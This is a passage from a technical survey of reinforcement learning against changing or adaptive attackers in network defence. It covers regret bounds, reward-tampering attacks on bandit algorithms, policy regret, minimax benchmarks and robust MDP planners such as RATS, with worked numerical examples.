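Wei and Luo's theorem bounds the regret by the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^{1/3} T^{2/3} + √T, up to logarithms, even if the learner doesn't know L or Δ. For a continuing run in a communicating MDP, this bound requires the learner to know either the maximum diameter or L or Δ. Without that knowledge, the bound again has an extra T^{3/4} term.

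Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, object that these tests almost never fail in runs of practical length. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test can measure a gap larger than 1. But at T = 100,000, Test 2 needs a gap of more than 11 to fail, even with the most favourable settings, and Test 1 needs one three times as large. The researchers put the shortest run in which the tests can fail at 1.24 billion steps. By their own formulas, that figure applies to Test 1, and Test 2 could begin to fail at about 80 million. A bandit problem is an MDP with one state, in which the learner picks one of several actions, or arms, and sees only that arm's reward. With two arms and Wei and Luo's own settings, the minimum is 143 billion steps. The regret bound exceeds the largest possible loss until T reaches about 4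 × 10¹⁴, which would take a defender acting a thousand times a second more than 12,000 years.

Their simulations support this. In a five-armed bandit problem with 100,000 steps, MASTER detected no changes in any of 4,000 runs per setting, and performed much like an algorithm that restarts at random. An algorithm with the likelihood ratio test did better, reporting about eight changes on average when there were ten of moderate size. But it missed most changes when they were small or frequent. It reported only about one change when there were ten small ones, and only 98 when there were 3,163 moderate ones.

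In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis and colleagues go further and argue that Wei and Luo's proof contains an error. MASTER uses a weighted coin toss to decide when to start each short copy. The proof assumes that knowing the block has not yet ended leaves the probability of a start unchanged. But the copies that have run affect the tests that decide when the block ends, so this knowledge does change the probability. The researchers know of no way to repair the proof. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, but they are largely the same group and propose rival algorithms. Even if the proof is faulty, the bound may still be true. The objection about practical run lengths does not depend on the error, and anyone can check it from the published thresholds.

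The rival algorithm for MDPs, also called DARLING, separates detection from learning. It runs a standard algorithm most of the time, but at regular intervals it spends a whole episode choosing actions at random. It uses these episodes only to look for changes in the rewards and transition probabilities, and restarts the standard algorithm when it finds one. In small MDPs its regret is of order √(S A H³ N T), where N is the number of changes, which matches a lower bound proved in the same paper. DARLING earned more reward than every competitor on ten benchmarks of 50,000 episodes, with up to 659 changes on average. The changes came at random times or followed a smooth schedule, so the experiments did not include an opponent who reacted to the algorithm.

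DARLING's guarantee requires changes to be far enough apart, and every state to have at least probability p of occurring at each step of a probing episode. DARLING did well in experiments even though almost all of them violated these conditions, but a network defender would have to worry about both. With p = 0.001 and CAGE 2's 145 actions, a particular state and action would occur together at a given step only once in 145,000 probing episodes on average. Random actions are also a poor way to probe a live network that contains traps.

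### Does an attacker stay within a budget?

Some attackers change slowly, because new exploits take time and money to develop. A budget is a reasonable model for an opponent who changes gradually, like the one to which Mao and colleagues apply their algorithm. But switching between tactics that an attacker already has may take almost no time or money. In the two-server game, each switch uses 1 unit of budget. The attacker who exploited the constant step size by switching every six days used T/6, for which the formula gives a loss of about 0.55 per day, compared with the 0.5 that tossing a coin guarantees.

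An attacker who stays within Δ may still violate the theorems' other assumption, that the attacker is oblivious and does not react to the learner. Cheung and colleagues require changes to be independent of the learner's policy, and Wei and Luo assume that the environment fixes all its reward functions before the run begins. An adaptive attacker can make the same amount of change at the moments that hurt the learner most, and separate lower bounds apply to that case.

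An attacker who knows that the defender uses a change detector can also try to stay below its threshold. A change that costs the defender x points per observation takes about c/x² observations to detect, where c is about 10 for very noisy rewards and a long earlier record. The damage before the alarm is then c/x:

| Cost per observation | Observations before the alarm | Total damage |
|---|---|---|
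| 0.1 | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| 0.01 | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| 0.003 | over a million | about 3,000 in a million steps |

Smaller changes do more damage because they last longer, but a loss of 3,000 points in a million steps is tolerable. If only one step in a hundred is a probe, detection takes a hundred times as long, and the worst damage rises to about 30,000 points.

Rapid changes are more dangerous than small ones. The likelihood ratio test compares the averages before and after a split. The attacker who follows the defender between the two servers repeats the same six-day cycle, so any two long periods have nearly the same average and the test may never raise an alarm. Gerogiannis and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee for bandit problems to changes that are detectable and far enough apart.

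Alternatively, the attacker can set off the alarm on purpose. In the earlier example, about 14 clean hours with the stolen password were enough to make the defender erase a record of 1,000. The attacker can then go back to phishing, wait for the defender to relearn how to handle it, and use the password again. A higher threshold makes this harder for the attacker but also lets real changes go unnoticed for longer.

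Some indirect evidence suggests that restarts can hurt a learner under attack. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) studies an attacker who can tamper with what the learner sees, up to a fixed total amount. The regret proof required restarts, but in the experiments they usually discarded useful information, and a version without them did exceptionally well. The attackers in the experiments were not trying to cause restarts, so the results do not show how much damage a deliberate attempt would do.

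### When the attacker falsifies the rewards

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) studies an attacker who alters the rewards a bandit algorithm receives so that it keeps choosing a target arm. Whenever the algorithm picks another arm, the attacker lowers the reward to make that arm look worse than the target. The algorithm soon mostly stops picking other arms, so the attacker seldom has to intervene. Against two popular algorithms, ε-greedy and UCB, the total tampering needed grows only logarithmically with time.

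Algorithms designed for rewards that change arbitrarily are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) presents attacks that work on any such algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. The attacker makes the learner pick a target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds, using total tampering that also grows more slowly than T. Low regret doesn't prevent this because the algorithm achieves it on the tampered rewards, for which the target arm is the best choice.

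*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives an extreme example in which the attacker tampers only in rounds whose number is a power of two, altering at most 20 rewards in a million rounds. The example uses an artificial learner, built to show how little tampering an attack can need, so the figure does not carry over to ordinary algorithms.

A variation budget does little to limit such attacks. An attacker who permanently lowers the rewards of all other arms by a fixed amount changes the environment only once, and it is stationary afterward. If the attack starts in the first round, the detector has no change to find.

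## What is provably out of reach against an attacker who reacts to the defender?

A variation budget protects a defender only while the attacker stays within it. Other guarantees put no limit on how often the attacker changes tactics, but they restrict what the attacker can change or lower the standard that the defender has to meet. Most of them use external regret, the shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight, with the attacker's actual moves held fixed. Over K episodes it is

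R(K) = max over π of Σ_k [ V(π, ν_k) − V(π_k, ν_k) ],

where π_k and ν_k are the policies that the defender and the attacker used in episode k. The comparator has to keep one policy throughout, which makes external regret easier to keep low than dynamic regret.

### If the attacker can change only the rewards

Suppose intruders always break in at the same rate but choose each day which data to steal. Their choice changes the harm a breach does but not how the network moves between states. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour began the study of such problems in 2009. According to *Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024), this early work assumed that the learner knows the transition probabilities and sees the whole reward function after each episode. Chi Jin, Tiancheng Jin and colleagues dropped both assumptions in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Bandit Feedback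 and Unknown Transition* (2019). Their learner sees only the rewards it collects, yet its regret over episodes of H steps is at most of order √(H³S²AK), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The method relies on a policy's occupancy measure, which lists the probability q(s, a) of being in state s and taking action a at each step. The policy's expected reward is the sum of q(s, a) · r(s, a). If the transitions are fixed, a policy has the same occupancy measure in every episode, and only r changes. After each episode, the learner shifts towards occupancy measures that would have earned more reward, with a penalty for large changes.

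For the small network, with three states, two actions and episodes of 24 hours, the bound, ignoring constants, is about 5 of the 24 available points per episode after 10,000 episodes, or 27 years, and about 0.5 after a million. For systems too large to list state by state, *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) cites a 2021 bound of order K^(14/15), which is about 0.4 per episode after a million episodes, before multiplying by other large factors.

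### The combination lock

This method fails if the attacker can also change the transitions, because the same policy then has a different occupancy measure in each episode. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) use a game that works like a combination lock to prove that, in general, no other method can replace it.

At each of H steps, the defender is in one of two rooms, numbered 0 and 1. One of them lies on the path to a high reward at the end. Before each episode the attacker tosses a coin for every step to decide which one. From a room on the path, only one of the defender's two actions leads to the next room on the path. That action is

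x_h ⊕ w,

where w is the number of the room, x_h is a digit of a secret binary code, and ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two digits is 1 and gives 0 otherwise. The code has one digit for each step and never changes.

A defender who knows the code can reach the high reward in every episode, however the coins fall, so the best fixed policy in hindsight does very well. A defender who does not know the code sees only a string of random room numbers, which reveal nothing about whether its actions were correct. It has to learn from the final reward alone, and a failure tells it only that at least one digit was wrong. The task is therefore as hard as a bandit problem with 2^H arms, one for each possible code. Tian and colleagues conclude that for any algorithm there is a game of this kind in which regret is at least of order

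min{ √(2^H · K), K }.

As long as K is below 2^H, the second term is smaller, and regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. For H = 20, this lasts for 1,048,576 episodes, or about 2,900 years at one episode a day, and each additional step doubles that number.

The attacker in this game is oblivious, since it tosses coins and ignores the defender. An algorithm that works against every attacker who might react must also work against this one, so allowing reactions cannot make the problem easier.

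Tian and colleagues assume that the defender can't see the attacker's actions. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows that seeing them doesn't guarantee low regret. If the attacker picks one of H simple policies at random before each episode, regret can still be at least of order min{K, 2^H}/H. If the attacker's moves can depend on everything that has happened in the episode, regret of order min{K, 2^H} is unavoidable even when the attacker uses one fixed policy. Such an attacker can imitate a system with a hidden state by choosing each next state with the probabilities that system would produce, and some of these systems take exponentially many episodes to learn.

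These are worst-case results. A real network usually gives the defender some feedback before the end of an incident, while the lock gives none. The results rule out an algorithm that works against every attacker, but one could still work against the attackers a particular firm is likely to meet.

### Too little data or too little computing power

The defender in the lock problem lacks information, so a faster computer would not help. Other results concern problems where the defender has enough information but cannot process it in time. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) bases its result on one called learning parity with noise. Someone picks a secret set of positions in a string of bits. Each example gives a random string and states whether it has an odd number of 1s in those positions, but a fixed share of these statements are false. The task is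 to find the secret set.

With 20 positions there are about a million possible sets. If 10 per cent of the statements are false, 200 examples are normally enough to identify the right set, and a laptop can check every set. With 200 positions, 2,000 examples are still enough, but there are about 10⁶⁰ possible sets, too many to check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding the right one, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that none exists.

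Bai and colleagues construct a game with two states and two actions for each player. If a polynomial-time algorithm could find the best response to any fixed attacker in this game, it could also be used to learn parity with noise. The attacker's policy depends on the history of the episode, so its moves can encode a parity. The same obstacle applies to any efficient algorithm with sublinear external regret, even if the attacker never reacts to earlier episodes and uses Markov policies, which depend only on the current state and step. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* had already reported this result.

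Liu, Wang and Jin prove a related result for a defender who knows the rules of the game and the attacker's short list of policies, and who learns after every episode which policy the attacker used. Even with these advantages, sublinear regret in polynomial time is impossible unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, which computer scientists consider very unlikely. Neither computational result rules out methods that are slow in the worst case but fast enough on a network of moderate size. The lock rules out those methods too, unless the defender gets more episodes or better feedback.

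### A comparator that remembers coin tosses

Sometimes regret is high because the comparator is unreasonable. In a single-state example from Liu, Wang and Jin, both players choose 0 or 1 at each of H steps per episode, and the defender earns 1 point if their choices match at the last step. The attacker always chooses at random, so no defender can expect more than half a point per episode.

With H = 20, the attacker's first 19 moves can form 524,288 different sequences, so in 1,000 episodes only about one pair of episodes is likely to share the same sequence. A policy chosen in hindsight can therefore look up these 19 moves in a table and get the last one right almost every time. It scores nearly 1,000 points against the defender's 500, so regret is about 500. Regret stays at about half a point per episode until the number of episodes approaches 2^H, even if the attacker reveals its policy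 after each one.

The table only records old coin tosses and would be useless in the next episode, so the defender has done nothing wrong. Limiting the comparator to Markov policies rules out the table. With this restriction, Liu, Wang and Jin achieve regret of order √K, provided that the attacker reveals its full policy after every episode, which few real attackers would do.

### When low external regret means heavy losses

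External regret can also be low when a defender is doing badly. Suppose that in each period a defender chooses between a firm defence, which costs 0.1, and a lenient one, which costs nothing. The attacker responds in the next period, causing a loss of 0.1 after a firm defence and 0.5 after a lenient one. Ignoring the first period, the results per period are as follows:

| Defence | Own cost | Loss from attacks | Total loss | External regret |
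|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lenient | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always firm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The defender who is always lenient has no external regret, because a firm defence against the same attacks would only have added 0.1 to its loss. The defender who is always firm loses less than half as much, but appears to lose 0.1 per period unnecessarily, because the regret calculation assumes that the attacks would have stayed mild without the firm defence.

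A learning algorithm that aims for low external regret will learn to be lenient, which is the wrong response here. Its external regret relative to always being lenient is exactly 0.1 times the number of periods in which it was firm. For that regret to grow more slowly than time, the share of firm periods must shrink to zero, and the average loss then rises to 0.5.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both minimise external regret, they end up defecting and earn 0.2 per round. If both play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, they earn 0.6, but their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

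### Policy regret and the attacker's memory

Policy regret is the shortfall against the best fixed policy, counting how the attacker would have reacted to that policy. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, describe the attacker by a rule f_k that turns the defender's policies so far, including the current one, into the attacker's policy for episode k. Policy regret is then

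PR(K) = max over π of Σ_k [ V(π, f_k(π, …, π)) − V(π_k, f_k(π_1, …, π_k)) ].

In the example above, always being firm has no policy regret, while always being lenient has a policy regret of 0.3 per period.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora show how the lowest achievable policy regret depends on the attacker. In the table, the defender has A actions and the attacker has B, and the bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

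| What limits the attacker | Policy regret after K episodes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | At least K in the worst case |
| Remembers only the last m policies | At least √(A^H · K) in the worst case |
| Also follows a rule that never changes | At least min{K, A^(HS)} in the worst case |
| Also consistent, with m = 1 | At most H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BK) |
| Also consistent, with larger m | Of order √K, with larger factors |

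**Unlimited memory.** The proof for an unrestricted attacker uses one who remembers the defender's policy in the first episode. For instance, one attacker might stay mild forever if the defender starts firm and harsh forever if it starts lenient, while another does the reverse. This is the "Heaven or Hell" problem again, except that restoring a backup doesn't help the defender, because it can't erase the attacker's memory.

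Limiting the attacker's memory does not help the defender if the attacker can change its rule from one episode to the next. Even an attacker with no memory can follow an arbitrary schedule, which brings back the exponential bound of the combination lock.

Even if the attacker's rule for responding to the defender never changes, it may be arbitrary, with unrelated responses to different defender policies. The defender then learns nothing about one policy by trying another, however similar they are. On the small network with 24-hour episodes, there are 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, deterministic policies to try.

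An attacker is **consistent** if its behaviour in a given state and step depends only on what the defender's recent policies do in that state and step. If two policies respond to a foothold at 3 p.m. in the same way, a consistent attacker with a foothold at that hour acts the same way against both. For m = 1, the defender on the small network then has to learn only 144 responses, one for each combination of 24 hours, three states and two actions.

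If the attacker responds to the defender's last m policies, where m is greater than 1, every change of policy sets the defender back, because the attacker is still partly responding to the old ones. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithm for this case therefore repeats each policy for many episodes and discards the data from the first m − 1. It needs to know an upper limit on m, and its bound gets worse if some reachable states are very rare.

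The guarantees that remain are weak for small amounts of data. For m = 1, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound for the small network exceeds the largest possible loss for about 370,000 episodes, or about a thousand years at one episode per day. Both algorithms also search the full set of policies, which is impractical when there are 2⁷² of them.

### Would a real attacker be consistent?

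Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for an attacker who pursues its own interests, and that playing optimally against a known defender requires it. That does not hold for an attacker who plans ahead. Suppose an attacker has a foothold with ten hours left in the episode and can breach the server at once. The defender only watches footholds. If the attacker stays quiet, the defender loses 0.4 per hour, or 4 points in all. If the attacker breaches the server, the outcome depends on what the defender does next:

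- A defender who only watches breaches loses 0.4 points in the first hour and 1 in each of the other nine, or 9.4 in all.
- A defender who restores the server at once loses 1.4 points, and the attacker is back outside a clean network.

An attacker who wants to do the most harm will breach the server in the first case and stay quiet for now in the second. But both defenders treat footholds identically, so the attacker is not consistent.

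Some attackers are probably close to consistent, such as a script that reacts to the defences on each machine without considering the rest of the network. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's results extend to attackers who are only approximately consistent, but for larger m the deviation adds a regret term proportional to K. A human intruder who studies how the firm handles breaches before deciding whether to cause one could deviate a lot from consistency.

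*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) replaces consistency with a smoothness condition and allows the defender to see only partial evidence of the state. Under this condition, if the defender's likely actions at some step change slightly, as judged from the attacker's own observations, the attacker's response at that step may change only slightly. The algorithm picks the most favourable model that fits the data and waits m − 1 episodes for the attacker to settle. It then keeps the best policy for that model for a limited number of episodes (2, 4, 8 and so on), stopping early if the new data contradict the model. Its policy regret is of order √K, and Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

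The smoothness condition also excludes an attacker who always plays a best response. In the two-server game, such an attacker always hits B if the defender guards A with probability 0.51, and A if that probability falls to 0.49. The attacker with the foothold violates the condition too, because its choice depends on what the defender would do at later steps.

A limit on memory may be unrealistic as well. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that an early move can affect play long after m rounds, even if every player remembers only a few rounds. Suppose an attacker repeats its last move unless the defender has just changed the passwords. This rule depends only on the previous round, but a single password change could alter the attacks for years. The researchers propose an alternative measure, RP-Regret, which lets the players' strategies depend on the history of play and lets the comparator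 change over time. It also grows in proportion to time in the worst case, unless the players' memories and the comparator's changes are limited. One of their algorithms directly achieves low RP-Regret if the opponents change their strategies slowly.

### Settling for the minimax value

If an attacker's only aim is to hurt the defender, and it plays a best response to the defender's policy in every episode, the best the defender can achieve is the minimax value V\*. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that policy regret then becomes the shortfall against V\*, which existing algorithms can keep low without assuming consistency. Tian and colleagues use the same benchmark for every kind of attacker:

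Σ_k [ V\* − V(π_k, ν_k) ].

The combination lock does not prevent the defender from matching the minimax value. That value is low because an attacker who controls the transitions could always lead the defender away from the high reward, so a defender can match it without ever finding the code.

Their algorithm, V-ol, does not need to see the attacker's actions. It works as follows:

1. For each state and step, keep one estimate of future reward and a running loss for each of the defender's actions.
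2. Choose actions at random, giving exponentially less weight to those with higher running losses.
3. After each step, update the estimate with the reward just earned, the estimate for the next state and a bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate.
4. Give recent samples extra weight, controlled by a parameter G.

The regret is at most of order √(G H⁵ S A K) + K H/G. With G = 1, which corresponds to an older version for training two players together, the second term grows in proportion to K, so the bound guarantees nothing. A larger G shrinks the second term but increases the first. Choosing G to balance the two terms gives regret of order H² (SA)^(1/3) K^(2/3), which does not depend on how many actions the attacker has. For the small network, the bound falls below the largest possible loss after about 83,000 episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. If the defender can see the attacker's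 actions, a related algorithm improves K^(2/3) to √K, but its regret depends on the number of those actions.

A defender who meets this standard may miss easy gains. Liu, Wang and Jin give the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second. Playing at random achieves the minimax value, an average of zero, but always playing paper would have won half the games and tied the rest.

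The defender may also miss the benefits of deterrence. In the example of firm and lenient defence, suppose the attacker can cause a loss of 0.5 in every period but chooses not to after a firm defence. The worst attacker would cause that loss regardless, so the minimax loss is 0.5 per period. A defender who is always lenient loses that much and has no regret by this measure, although being firm would have cut the loss to 0.2. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026), for example, still uses the minimax value as a benchmark.

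### Limiting how much or when the attacker can tamper

Another approach is to let the guarantee weaken as the attacker tampers more. In *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2023), Tiancheng Jin and colleagues allow the rewards to change arbitrarily and use a number C to measure how far the transitions depart from fixed ones. Regret over K episodes is at most of order √K + C. If the attacker tampers with the transitions in 1 per cent of a million episodes, and each of these adds 1 to C, the bound is about 11,000, or 0.011 per episode, ignoring other factors.

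The defender doesn't need to know when the tampering happens, but a persistent attacker can make C grow in proportion to K. Even one permanent change of tactics halfway through the run does this, because no single set of transition probabilities fits both halves. The same change would use up very little of a variation budget, because it would count only once.

Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, point out that large deviations at just one state make such corruption bounds useless. They instead let the attacker choose the transitions freely, but only at Λ fixed steps of each episode. Their algorithm keeps a separate record for each possible outcome of these vulnerable steps. Given such an outcome, the rest of the episode follows fixed probabilities, so the occupancy-measure method works again. Regret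 is of order

H · √( S^(2Λ+1) · A^(Λ+1) · K ),

which is exponential in Λ instead of H. On the small network, every additional vulnerable step multiplies the number of episodes needed by 18:

| Vulnerable steps Λ | Episodes before the bound beats the largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 108 |
| 3 | about 35,000 |
| 5 | about 11 million |

If every step is vulnerable, Schlisselberg and colleagues report that the best achievable regret is of order √((SA)^H · K), and (SA)^H is about 5 × 10¹⁸ for this network. The figures in the table assume the defender knows which steps are vulnerable. If it does not, a variant of the method still works, but its regret grows as K^(2/3).

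This model could suit a network that attackers can reach only during a nightly maintenance window. It does not cover an intruder who chooses when to attack, because the vulnerable steps must be the same in every episode. The bound also ignores how the attacker would have responded to a different defence, because any measure of external regret evaluates the comparator on the transitions that actually occurred.

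## What does planning for the worst case protect against, and what does it cost?

A defender that plans for the worst case picks the policy whose worst result is best, given everything the attacker might do. It does not try to predict the attacker's next move. V-ol approaches this standard by trial and error, while a planner computes the policy in advance and so needs a model of what the attacker can do.

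### The price of a guarantee

In the two-server game, a defender who guards server A with probability p loses 1 − p per day on average if the attacker always hits A, and p per day if the attacker always hits B. The larger of these losses is smallest at p = ½, where both equal 0.5. The minimax policy is therefore to toss a fair coin each day, which loses 0.5 per day on average against every attacker.

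The worst-case plan loses an average of 0.5 points per day, even against attackers who are easy to beat. Against the original attacker, who hits A on 80 per cent of days, always guarding A loses only 0.2 per day. The worst-case plan therefore loses an extra 0.3 points per day against this attacker, or about 110 a year. But if the attacker switches to B, always guarding A loses a point every day, while the worst-case plan still loses only 0.5.

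Suppose the defender assigns probability w to the original attacker still being at work, and 1 − w to facing one who best-responds. Always guarding A then has an expected loss of 1 − 0.8w per day. This is below the coin toss's 0.5 only if w exceeds 62.5 per cent, so a defender who is less confident than that should toss the coin.

A defender who can rule out some tactics can be less cautious. If the defender knows the attacker will hit A on 60 to 90 per cent of days, always guarding A loses at most 0.4 per day, a better guarantee than flipping a coin gives.

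### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust MDP extends this reasoning to problems with many states. Its transition probabilities are unknown but belong to an uncertainty set, and the planner evaluates each policy under the worst model in that set. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin et al., 2024) traces the framework to two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

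If U(s, a) is the set of possible transition probabilities for action a in state s, the robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′) · V(s′) ].

This equation differs from the ordinary one only in the minimum. Robust value iteration starts with any guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds are enough to reduce an error of 100 points to 1.

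Suppose a defender can either patch a vulnerable server or isolate it. A successful patch earns 10 points, a failed patch earns 0, and isolation always earns 6. A planner that assumes patches succeed with probability 0.8 values patching at 8, so it patches. A robust planner that is given only a range of 0.5 to 0.9 uses the lowest probability, values patching at 5, and isolates. On average, isolating earns 2 points less than patching if the true probability is 0.8, but 1 point more if the attacker has pushed it down to 0.5.

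Only the lower end of the range of patch success rates affects this decision. The robust planner would isolate even if the upper end were 99 per cent, and would patch if it could raise the lower end above 60 per cent.

### Why change inside the set is already covered

Most theory about robust MDPs assumes that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state and action independently of its other choices. Zouitine and colleagues quote Iyengar's description of rectangularity as "a sort of independence assumption" that most theoretical results need.

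For discounted rewards, rectangularity has a useful consequence. Against a fixed defence, an attacker who can change the model every hour can do no more damage than one who picks a model once and keeps it:

1. Let V be the defender's worst-case value when the attacker can change the model at any time.
2. In each state, the attacker does most harm by picking the probabilities that minimise the immediate reward plus the discounted V of the next state.
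3. V does not depend on the hour, so the same choice is worst every time the network returns to that state.
4. Because the set is rectangular, these choices together form a single model inside it. An attacker who adopts this model and never changes it does the same damage.

A robust policy's guarantee therefore holds for any change within the set, however fast, including changes made in response to the defender. Suppose the hourly foothold risk on the small network can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.2. With γ = 0.99, a defender who restores at the first foothold has a discounted value of at least 83.5 from a clean network, compared with 91.0 if the risk stays at 0.1. A phisher who keeps switching the risk between 0.1 and 0.2 requires a large variation budget, but cannot push the defender's value below 83.5.

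By the same argument, a speed limit on how the attacker changes the environment is sometimes useless. A model that never changes satisfies any speed limit, so if the set is rectangular and the attacker can start anywhere in it, slow attackers are as dangerous as fast ones. Zouitine and colleagues note that a worst case of the original problem is then still possible under the limit. A speed limit improves the guarantee only if the planner knows something about where the attacker starts, or if the set is not rectangular.

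### Guarding against impossible attackers

Rectangular sets can contain models that no real process would produce. Zouitine and colleagues give the example of a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. Under rectangularity, the adversary can make the pendulum heavy at one moment and light the next. A controller that prepares for this will be more cautious than any real pendulum requires.

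Such combinations may be realistic for an attacker. Suppose the attacker has only one team, which can either send phishing emails, raising the hourly foothold risk from 0.1 to 0.2, or sabotage repairs, halving their chance of success. If the team does the same job all year, a defender who restores at the first foothold earns about 0.83 per hour, whichever job it is. A rectangular set also allows both effects at once, which lowers the guarantee to about 0.71.

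The team cannot do both jobs in the same hour, but it can send emails while the network is clean and switch to sabotage once it has a foothold. The defender then earns exactly 0.71. The lower guarantee is too cautious only if switching jobs takes the team a long time.

Rectangularity causes a different problem in the two-server game, because it lets the adversary choose a separate model for each of the defender's actions. Whichever server the defender guards, the worst model is an attack on the other. The robust planner therefore expects to lose 1 point per day whatever it does, and tossing a coin seems not to help. This set describes an attacker who sees the defender's choice before striking. If the attacker has to commit first, the planner should use a Markov game or a set that makes the adversary choose one model for all the actions in a state.

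One way to tie states together is to let a few underlying factors determine all the transition probabilities. Zouitine and colleagues credit such a model to Vineet Goyal and Julien Grand-Clément. One factor might be the size of the attacker's team, which would affect every machine on the network at once.

### Planning from a snapshot

Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use what the planner knows about the present. Their planner has a snapshot, meaning the correct transition probabilities and rewards at the current time t₀, but does not know how they will change. It assumes only that they change gradually:

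W₁( p_t(· | s, a), p_t′(· | s, a) ) ≤ L_p · |t − t′| and |r_t − r_t′| ≤ L_r · |t − t′|.

These are Lipschitz conditions, which cap the rate of change. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least total work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Moving probability to a nearby state therefore adds less to W₁ than moving the same amount to a distant state.

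The range of models the planner considers widens with time from the snapshot at t₀. For a future time t, it includes all transition probabilities within L_p · |t − t₀| of those in the snapshot. An action's expected reward can change by up to (L_p + L_r) · |t − t₀|, because it depends on both the rewards and the probabilities of the next states. For example, if the foothold risk is 0.1 now and can change by at most 0.01 per hour, the worst case is a risk of 0.11 in one hour and 0.2 in ten.

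Their algorithm, RATS (Risk-Averse Tree Search), works like a chess program that assumes the best reply from its opponent:

1. Starting from the current state, build a tree of all possible actions and next states up to a fixed depth.
2. Estimate the value of each state at the bottom of the tree with a rule of thumb.
3. Work back up. For each action, use the worst model possible at that time, and for each state, keep the best action.
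4. Take the best action at the top of the tree, observe the next state, get a new snapshot and start again.

RATS limits how far each future model can be from the snapshot, but not how far consecutive models can be from each other. In the example, it allows the foothold risk to be 0.01 nine hours from now and 0.2 ten hours from now, although the true limit allows a rise of only 0.01 in that hour. Lecarpentier and Rachelson accept this extra caution because tracking the whole sequence of models would make the problem much harder.

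They also give a formula for the worst transition probabilities, which starts from today's distribution and moves probability proportionally from the other next states to the worst one. They present the formula as exact, but it can underestimate the danger. Suppose there are three possible next states, each at distance 1 from the others. Two have probability 0.5 each and are worth 10 and 1, and the third has probability zero and is worth 0. The expected value is 5.5. If an adversary can move a quarter of the probability, the formula takes an eighth from each of the first two states and gives 4.125. Taking the whole quarter from the state worth 10 gives 3. A planner that relies on the formula may therefore overestimate the value it can guarantee.

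The search also grows quickly with depth. The number of states at the bottom of a tree d steps deep can grow as (SA)^d. For the small network, with three states and two actions, looking ten hours ahead takes about 60 million states. At γ = 0.99, an error in the rule of thumb keeps about 90 per cent of its size by the time it reaches the top of that tree, so the result still depends heavily on the rule's accuracy.

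### The slippery bridge

Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a small grid. The agent starts in the middle and can cross a bridge on the left or the right to reach a goal, which gives a reward of 1. The goal on the right is closer. Falling into a hole gives a reward of -1, and the discount factor is 0.9. At first every move works as intended, but over time the agent becomes more likely to slip sideways on one or both bridges.

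They compared RATS with two other planners, one that assumed the snapshot would last forever and one that knew exactly how the bridges would change. The table shows each planner's average discounted return, with the average over its worst 5 per cent of episodes in brackets.

| Bridge that becomes slippery | RATS | Assumes no change | Knows the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.03 (−0.81) | 0.48 (−0.90) | 0.47 (−0.90) |
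| Both equally | −0.03 (−0.81) | −0.46 (−0.90) | −0.08 (−0.81) |
| Right | 0.67 (0.10) | −0.78 (−0.90) | 0.66 (−0.03) |

RATS always set out to the left, because the right-hand route could become dangerous. It scored about 0.5 lower than a planner that assumed no change when only the left bridge became slippery, and about 1.45 higher when only the right one did. Its lowest average score was −0.03, against −0.78 for the other planner. But RATS did not prevent disasters, and in two of the three cases its worst episodes ended almost as badly as the other planner's.

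The experiment ran only 96 episodes per planner, so each figure for the worst 5 per cent rests on at most about five episodes. No planner can do better on average than one that knows the future, so RATS's slight leads over that planner are probably due to chance. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, asked for a comparison with at least one more method from earlier work on changing environments or game theory. The bridges also changed in the same way whichever route the agent took, so the experiment did not test RATS against an opponent who reacts.

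### Attackers who cannot change direction quickly

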